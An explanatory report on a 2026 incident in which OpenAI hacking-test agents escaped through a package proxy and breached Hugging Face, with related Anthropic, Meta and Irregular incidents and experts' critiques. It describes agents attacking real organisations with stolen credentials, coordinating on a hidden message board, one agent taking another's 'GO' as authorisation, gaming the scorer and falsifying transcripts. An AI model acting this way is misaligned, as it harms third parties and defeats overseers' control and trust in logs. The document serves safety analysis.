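# How outside security experts judge the safety culture and testing security of frontier AI developers

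## What is being tested, and who are the outside critics?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. They test whether a new model can do serious harm, for example by hacking, often with the usual safeguards switched off. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, have reported incidents of their own.

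Outside security experts have asked whether the testers had secured these environments properly. That engineering question raises a broader one about safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk, warnings and bad news.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control among the areas the company assesses. Decisions about a model's safeguards depend on the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for the most serious risks, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome. If the test understates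 what the model can do, the safeguards will probably be too weak.

Testers switch protections off so that they can measure what the model itself can do. A released model has usually been trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the screening makes using *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks that all start from real software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the tasks with the filters off and none with the default filters on, when 88.2% of attempts were blocked before the agent had used a single tool. A tester who saw only the filtered result would learn that the filter works, but almost nothing about what the model could do for an attacker who got around it.

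Testing with "safeguards off" can still leave some safeguards in place. The access programmes that Wang and colleagues used removed the filters but did not change the model's training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. Testers outside the developers also work with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside cyber and biosecurity testers who tried models both with and without mitigations, and AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests with some filters disabled and with access to the open internet.

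The test machine then holds a model whose abilities are close to those of a capable attacker. TechInformed reported that OpenAI rates a model "High" in cyber if it could write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it.) In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the higher "Critical" threshold.

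Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model that Wang and colleagues tested, solved 157 benchmark tasks with standard software defences disabled. When the researchers turned those defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Most tasks were too hard for both models, even though the agents started from a known bug. The models' skill as attackers was therefore uneven, though later models have advanced beyond those in the study.

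Another figure in the same study is more worrying for anyone who has to secure the test machine. GPT-5.5 reached the protected data 210 times, but in 90 of those cases it used a weakness other than the one in its instructions. Sometimes it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, agents concluded that the assigned flaw led nowhere and searched for another. A benchmark designer can exclude these successes, but the engineer who runs the sandbox has to assume that the agent will search it for weaknesses too.

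### A cyber test run from start to finish

An agent is an AI model that has tools and acts over many steps with little human direction, and a run is one agent's single attempt at one task. At the start of an ExploitGym run, the agent receives the source code of a vulnerable program, instructions for building it, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it does not receive the patch that fixed the flaw. The program under attack runs on a separate target. That target contains the flag, a string of characters that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

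The model runs outside the sandbox, the computing environment that should keep the agent's actions from affecting anything beyond it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the usual process. The model generates a request for an action, such as running a command. Test software outside the sandbox sends the command in and returns the output to the model, which then generates its next request. GPT-5.5 averaged about 375 model calls and 70 minutes per ExploitGym task, with a two-hour limit. In internal tests, OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow.

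AISI divides the isolation of such a sandbox into three parts: which tools the model may use, whether it can break out onto the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, each run in its system had its own container, a lightweight compartment on a larger machine, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately and varied the rules by workload. Some runs were to have no internet access, while others could reach web content through a controlled cache.

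Even a run without internet access may need software packages, because programs depend on code libraries. These usually come from a package proxy, an internal server that downloads and stores packages so that the sandboxed machines don't have to contact the internet themselves. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory. A proxy removes much of the direct traffic, but it is a complicated piece of software that both the agent and the outside world can reach. A flaw in it can therefore allow egress (traffic leaving the environment) even when every direct connection is blocked. In July 2026, the agents got out through such a flaw.

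Runs also share equipment, which a diagram of a single run would not show. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments of that month launched tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had a separate sandbox, but they used the same package server, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

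When the agent submits a flag, a scorer checks whether it is correct. In the published design, the agent must also have used the assigned vulnerability, and another AI model judges this from the record of the run. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not implement this check, although the agents expected it and put much effort into trying to fool it. Not every task in the benchmark has a proven solution, so an agent may spend its whole budget on a problem that nobody can solve by the permitted route.

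The run leaves a transcript of the agent's actions and written reasoning, the proxy's stored files, and network and security logs. These records are easier to collect than to analyze. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Reading a transcript a month later can explain an accident, but to prevent one, a monitor has to examine the sequence of actions during the run, and someone must have the power to stop the run.

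### Weight theft, misuse and escape from a test

Three separate problems go by the name of AI security, and a developer can do well on one of them and badly on another.

One risk is the theft of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or filters. Defending against theft means restricting access to the files, encrypting them, vetting staff and limiting how much data can leave the building.

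Misuse occurs when someone with an account asks a released model for help with an attack. To prevent it, the developer relies on refusals, classifiers and rules about who gets which capabilities. Babu (2025), in *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk*, reported that OpenAI would explore a tiered access programme offering enhanced capabilities to qualifying users who work on cyber defence.

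In an escape from a test, the developer starts the agent, gives it tools and tells it to attack a target, and the agent then reaches systems outside the exercise. This can happen without a thief or a malicious customer. Developers protect against it with containment, which consists of the sandbox, network limits, restrictions on which credentials the agent can reach, monitoring, and the ability to stop a run.

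OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the dangerous output in these evaluations. Wijk and colleagues, who did not investigate the point, think the cyber classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is useful evidence about misuse, but it provides little reassurance about the security of testing, because the test was designed to run without those classifiers and containment depended on the sandbox alone.

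The problems can still overlap. An agent that gains administrator rights on a developer's research network is an intruder that started inside it, so defences designed mainly to detect break-ins from outside may miss it. Anyone checking whether the weights were safe would then need to know how well the test network was separated from where the company stores them.

### The outside critics and their interests

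Security practitioners, who defend networks for a living, quickly recognised familiar mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised defenders to treat test harnesses as security-relevant environments, with no path to production credentials or the open internet. It also warned that blocking ordinary web traffic does not block every connection to the outside, and cited an earlier weakness in ChatGPT's code sandbox, which had left another type of network traffic open until OpenAI fixed it in February 2026. Practitioners base such advice on long experience of how systems fail, but they usually lack knowledge of the particular system. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), for instance, reconstructed events from the video of a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

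Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta and co-founded the start-up Abundant Security, also acknowledges that he does not know the details of OpenAI's test set-up. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he calls this kind of testing normal but says that OpenAI probably should have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world.

Academics are more independent of the companies but often have no better information. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School said that the environment appeared neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. His point about monitoring had a firmer basis than most because it drew on OpenAI's own announcement that it had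 added checks on an agent's full sequence of actions. Academics who study the strongest models directly may have to give up some independence. University researchers designed ExploitGym, but their co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they needed the companies' permission to test without filters.

Specialist evaluators can see much more. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, supplied the three investigators behind the report by Wijk and colleagues. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. Their access changed the story. The Storm Center, which had only the early disclosures, described a model that broke into the place where the answer key was kept; Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information about how the scorer worked.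 (OpenAI's own report still describes a search for solutions.)

OpenAI set the dates and the questions in scope for this access, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. The investigators also disclose that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that the fear of discouraging future invitations affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with broad access. That may well be good policy, but METR has a stake in it because it would mean more work for organisations like METR.

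Government institutes are backed by public authority but may not have legal power over the developers. Shepparton News reported that AISI receives advanced models under voluntary agreements, so the institute too has reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories. AISI also has an incident of its own to explain, which gives it first-hand knowledge of how containment fails and a stake in how harshly others judge such failures.

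Vendors are the most mixed group. CrowdStrike, a large security company, helped validate OpenAI's findings, but as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran the tests behind the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, according to Kovacs, and has begun to publish reports on the causes, so it is reporting on its own work. Other firms are less directly involved. Kelly argues on the Waxell company blog that the permissive conditions of AISI's test can resemble the way businesses deploy agents internally. The comparison is reasonable, but readers of any company blog should check whether the author's employer sells a product meant to fix the problem described.

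Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators had wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, and the Storm Center recommended treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it. Much of that corroboration now exists. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, and later published a forensic reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions by the intruder, according to InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox*. Together with the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, this makes it very hard to believe that the incident was invented, although a company can still describe a real accident in a way that flatters its product.

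## What went wrong at OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI kept running hacking tests that relied on a package proxy its agents had already learned to misuse. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm to similar activity and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, the company discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the proxy. Two days later, it restarted its cyber tests with a rebuilt proxy. Agents reached the internet again within hours and got into Hugging Face's systems within four days.

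This sequence comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The evidence is strongest for the attack itself, because Hugging Face had its own records and Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' transcripts. The account of May and June, the period that matters most for judging the missed warnings, relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements, since nearly all the data that the outside investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI has few reasons to invent warnings that it failed to act on, so those admissions are probably reliable, but its explanations for not acting deserve more caution.

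### The warnings before the attack

The earliest known case of an OpenAI agent writing its own file to the proxy dates from 20 April. The pattern became clearer in May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents in Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying. The proxy, Artifactory, was one of the few tools it could reach, and it tried to make the proxy fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

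Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the same server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own. They didn't have to break in, because the shared login OpenAI had given its agents to install software also let them leave messages.

By 26 May, agents had used information from the message board to help them find a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the proxy. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload, which had limited web access, found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the platform and set up a relay to the rest of the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led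 to the July attack, but the activity showed, more than six weeks earlier, that agents would use other people's credentials on Hugging Face when a task was difficult.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test found a previously unknown flaw in an old part of the proxy's login system and gave themselves administrator rights. They created an account that would remain after their runs ended, and within days they could execute commands on the server.

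A security tool raised an alert on 27 June after something inside the research network had systematically searched it for open services. Responders traced the search to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the proxy as a message board and a stepping stone into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice in its account of that day. One plausible explanation is that network scanning looked normal in a test of hacking ability, where agents are supposed to probe their targets. But the responders had already established that this probing went through shared infrastructure outside the exercise. The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their heavy traffic made the proxy unavailable late on 4 July.

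OpenAI did a proper clean-up only after the service failed. On 5 July, responders found the unauthorised account and the tools the agents had installed. They took the proxy offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the proxy's developer. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach the internet through it later that day failed. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

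Those repairs closed the route to administrator access that the agents had used in June. But hacking agents that were denied internet access still shared a complicated server that was connected to it. OpenAI had also cleared the message board without dealing with what the models had learned from it. The research model behind most of the later attack had been in training during the weeks when the board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the post that accompanied the technical report, describes how probing beyond the permitted environment increased during one of the training runs that produced this model. Training reinforced the behaviour because it sometimes earned a reward, and clearing the board did not remove it from the model.

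### Five days in July

The first runs in the investigators' dataset began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website, the public bug tracker of an open-source project.

That afternoon, agents built a new message board out of folder names on the proxy. Another board, which became the main one, appeared at about 23:00, when an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

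These totals are estimates. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1.2 million entries on the server, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The participants were a small minority of all the agents that OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, while a few refused on ethical grounds.

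Agents went looking for help partly because some tasks were impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the hacking that the tasks required. They expected the scorer to reject those answers, but it would have accepted them, so the days they spent breaking into another company's systems gained them nothing on the test.

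On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines that hosted their test environments. OpenAI's network rules stopped one of them from connecting directly to the internet, so it went through the proxy. Agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later activity. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

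The attack on Hugging Face's own servers began early on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make one of them disclose internal information, including production credentials. By about 16:00, agents could run their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

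WeLiveSecurity (2026) disputes that the attack was too fast to stop, and calls it a human failure to control the agents. The dates largely support this. Parts of the intrusion were very quick, but OpenAI had more than three days to notice that its repaired environment was open, between the first unauthorised internet access after the restart and the first breach of a Hugging Face server.

OpenAI's responders did not end the attack either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

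### From the alert to the connection with Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, agents continued to attack OpenAI's research systems. On 13 July, they had stolen a key that could create valid administrator logins for the proxy, and it still worked six days later.

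At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the proxy. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Some of the most serious access inside OpenAI happened during those five and a half hours. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted this access. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Just over an hour later, agents took control of a machine that hosted the proxy, then created another administrator account.

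They also used the credentials they had collected to create public entry points into OpenAI's network, which may have exposed part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. Responders first tried to stop the runs long after the alert, which suggests that they lacked either a clear reason to stop them immediately or a fast way to do it.

Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into its systems. They found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

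OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut off outbound network traffic from the research environment and later removed the proxy. Its first public accounts made the problem sound narrower than it was. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 28 July the company had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. But the August report describes misuse by agents in training runs in May, and how agents from a different internal model regained administrator access to the proxy on 19 July.

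### What each control lacked

OpenAI had several controls, but many depended on the proxy working as intended. The table compares what the controls were meant to do with the gaps the incident exposed.

| Control | What OpenAI intended | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Agents would get packages and approved web content through internal servers | Firm limits on what those servers could contact |
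| Shared credentials | All agents could install packages with one login | A separate, read-only identity for each run |
| Separation between runs | Each agent would work alone in its own container | Separation on the package server that the agents shared |
| Monitoring | Security tools would flag suspicious network and account activity | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and a way to connect earlier warnings |
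| Authority to stop | On-call staff would investigate alerts and advise on the response | Clear rules for when to stop, and a quick way to halt every affected run |

The network rules worked against direct connections, as the blocked attempt on 9 July shows. Their weakness was the exception for software packages, because agents repeatedly found ways to make Artifactory contact other addresses. A separate barrier between the proxy and the internet that allowed only approved package sources would have made a flaw in the proxy much less useful to the agents.

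OpenAI says one purpose of its network design was to show which model had done what. The shared login undermined this, because when many agents use the same credentials, responders cannot easily identify a single agent from its login or cut off only that agent. OpenAI removed the login from new workloads in early July, but the rebuilt proxy still accepted some requests from users who had not logged in. The agents used this access to create their new message board. It also helped them on 19 July, when they found material from the earlier attack in parts of the proxy that anyone on the network could read.

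Separate containers did little to isolate the runs once the agents could all leave messages in the same place. An agent could pass on its discoveries before its run ended, and a new agent could continue the work with a fresh budget. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A security test of one agent in one sandbox would probably have missed most of this.

The most important gap in monitoring was that OpenAI did not check the agents' written reasoning, often called their chain of thought, during these evaluations. It already did so in many training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents. Agents had written plainly that they were attacking another company and that this was probably unauthorised. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

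That estimate is plausible but favourable to the company. OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what the July agents had done, then tested them on the same incident. Detection would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, people investigated an alert and identified the misuse, but the run continued.

Agents did not need human approval to move from the test to an outside system. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent taking part in the attack then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it. A network control could have blocked the connection regardless of what the agents had agreed.

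### Did the sandboxes hold?

OpenAI's early statements described a flaw in the package proxy, and The Stack concluded from them in July that the design of the sandboxes had not been the problem. Its article compared the incident with a 1 July talk by Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, about how the company isolates agents.

Bhardwaj explained that ordinary containers share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that runs them, so an attacker who exploits the kernel may gain control of the whole machine. He favoured microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. An agent that takes over a microVM still has to break through another layer to reach the host machine. Bhardwaj said this makes escape considerably harder but still possible.

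OpenAI's August report shows that the July reading was wrong. On 9 July, an agent gained root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the research environment to use a microVM. Some evidently had not been using one, so the approach that Bhardwaj presented had not reached the whole environment.

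Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents had escaped from their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. A transcript could then show a command that the agent had not really run. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such false entries. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

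OpenAI, by contrast, maintains that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The company may mean a different set of logs, but the investigators say explicitly that agents altered output in the transcripts the investigators received. This matters for the design of monitoring, because an agent that can interfere with the system recording its actions can also damage the evidence of a sandbox breach.

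iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in Linux and containers, makes the general point that kernel vulnerabilities prevent containers from containing. The events of 19 July are a good example. Agents used a kernel flaw to leave one of the proxy's containers and take over the machine underneath. That machine supported the package service, so a rule that covered only the agents' own sandboxes would not have protected it.

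Stronger sandboxes alone would not have prevented the attack. Agents reached the internet through the proxy on 8 July, the day before OpenAI records the first takeover of a virtual machine. When the network rules blocked the second agent on 9 July, it also used the proxy. A microVM would have left that route open if it had access to the same vulnerable server.

### Testing the practitioners' criticism

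Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, questioned the proxy as soon as OpenAI disclosed the incident. He told The Stack that agents did not need access to a caching proxy to install software. They could ask a human or an agent outside the sandbox for a package, which would then appear in a read-only location.

This is the most useful of the design criticisms, because following it would have addressed two failures. Agents could not have left messages in a store they couldn't change, and a store without its own internet connection could not have fetched web pages for them. OpenAI replied, in effect, that some workloads needed packages or web access and that its controls balanced security with usefulness. Keirstead's method would slow tests in which agents need unexpected software, and a human could hardly approve every request from tens of thousands of agents. But ExploitGym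 has a fixed set of tasks, so engineers could probably have prepared most of the packages in advance.

Keirstead also said that high-security tests commonly sit behind a hardware data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A diode could let packages into a test network without letting anything out by the same path, but it could not isolate the whole sandbox, because the two-way connection to the model would have to stay open and would need its own protection.

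Keirstead's third criticism, that OpenAI appeared to have had no monitoring of the environment beyond a record of the model's output, went too far. The company's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, though it had not yet published those dates when he spoke. The alerts arguably make OpenAI look worse, because its systems had detected part of the problem and its staff had allowed the run to continue.

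Luta Security said that a single vulnerable package proxy had stood between the model and the internet. Later evidence largely supports this. OpenAI had other network controls, but none of them stopped traffic that the agents made the proxy send.

Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, had the full August report when he criticized OpenAI. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory but failed to add monitoring that would catch further exploits. He called this failure "nothing short of negligence".

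The first part of his claim is sound. By 5 July, responders had found an administrator-level compromise of the proxy. For the next two days, OpenAI lists repairs and restrictions but does not mention closer monitoring. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and the next alert OpenAI describes came more than 11 days later. Whether this was negligence depends on what a careful company would have done at the time, which is less obvious for a kind of attack nobody had seen before. Still, watching a recently compromised server more closely after putting it back into service is a basic precaution that requires no special knowledge of AI.

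OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is true of important steps, including the June takeover of the proxy and the route agents used to get out in July, and no one could have patched those flaws beforehand. The company also says it had tested and validated the sandbox.

The explanation covers only part of the incident. The first message board worked through ordinary use of a shared login, and the 14 Hugging Face credentials were already public. The kernel flaw was also already public on 19 July, when OpenAI's machine was still running a vulnerable version. Most importantly, the company knew by early July that agents could find new flaws in this server. Although it could not have predicted the next flaw, it could have assumed there would be one and limited what an agent could reach by using it.

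A second explanation is that, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Willison (2026), writing on 8 August, could see how a company might miss a few training agents leaving messages in filenames. The report that OpenAI published 18 days later weakens that excuse, because one team had noticed the board in late May and responders had identified it again on 27 June. Both discoveries came before the clean-up, but word of them had not reached the people who decided that testing could resume.

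In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying post, published the same day, it says they "should have" and accepts that weak escalation contributed to the incident. The post mentions the observation in late May but not the alert of 27 June, which was the clearer missed opportunity because responders considered whether to stop a specific run.

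OpenAI may have received earlier warnings. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that, after tests in which models escaped their environments, people warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI's technical report does not establish who gave any such warning or what managers did with it, so the reported warning should carry less weight than the dated alerts.

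In an interview for *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI had relied on a fixed assessment made at the start of the test. A long-running agent can acquire new abilities as it works, and he thinks the developer should reconsider after each change whether to let the task continue. Alabi was speaking in July with limited information, but his description fits the later evidence well. Agents that began with a package installer gained a way to communicate, then internet access, then administrator rights, and OpenAI let the tests go on after each change.

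Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from new runs that used a different flaw, and OpenAI might have repaired the proxy and restarted the tests a week earlier than it did. The decision on 7 July mattered more. By then, responders had enough evidence to treat the proxy itself as unsafe for hacking tests, and they could have kept those tests offline until the agents had another way to get software. OpenAI removed the proxy from the research environment only after the attack, when it already knew whose systems the agents had entered.

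## Did other developers and testers make the same mistakes?

At the other organisations that reported incidents in 2026, the agents mostly didn't have to break through a barrier to reach the internet. Irregular, an outside firm that tested models for Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, left internet connections open by mistake. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. But Anthropic, Irregular and AISI repeated OpenAI's mistake of not watching the runs closely enough to stop an agent when it first attacked a real target.

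### Anthropic's four incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic carried out after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same company, and the other two each involved a different one. Irregular had built the test environments for all six.

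The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a flag on another machine. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have internet access. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released products.

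Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Irregular had given the fictional target almost the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found and attacked the real company's website. In July, Anthropic reported that across the four runs the model had taken credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In a September follow-up, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

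Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

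The test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then searched about 9,000 other addresses and broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic initially found this encouraging. When its researchers replayed the run from that point, however, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original stop may have been luck.

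The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agents that Anthropic relied on to search its records in July missed a batch of transcripts, and the company found the incident in August while collecting material for METR. The model had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. It tried seven more times. It eventually found a way onto the internet, took administrator control of a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

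A working way to end the task might well have prevented this. In a later experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and every time, the model did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Nobody noticed any of these attacks as they happened. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't detected them either. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The review found all four incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but AI reviewers can miss incidents. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

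### Several open routes

Anthropic attributes all four incidents to a misconfiguration, but the models got online in three different ways. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. The research model's machine was offline, so it went through its targets, which were connected to the internet. The early Opus 4.6 had used the same path in January, and the path was still open when the research model found it, in April at the earliest.

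An engineer who tested only the agent's own machine would have found the direct connection but missed the path through the targets. The missing safeguard was a check of every machine the agent could reach. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have tested all the access paths beforehand, watched the logs during the runs and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

### What the false instructions explain

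In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said the models arguably had good reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise, because it had told Claude there was no internet access. By September, the company had decided that this view relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but kept attacking it. Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mix of biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no sign that the models had any goal beyond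 the exercise.

Better instructions would have helped, but probably not enough. In July, Anthropic said Claude would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Its later experiments suggest that was optimistic for Mythos 5. A reminder to touch only the named systems stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The real runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Opus 4.7 responded better, and a note from the operator prohibiting access kept it from touching the real company's systems at all. The percentages come from replays of a few transcripts and may not apply to other tests, but they are a good reason not to rely on a prompt as a barrier.

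### Meta, Google and a second OpenAI case

OpenAI had an incident with Irregular too, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for security professionals, OpenAI's model had also been told it was offline when it was not. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real site while treating it as part of the exercise.

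Meta learned about its case from Irregular. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* quotes a statement in which Meta said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective. The magazine reported that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let the model reach the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal environment.

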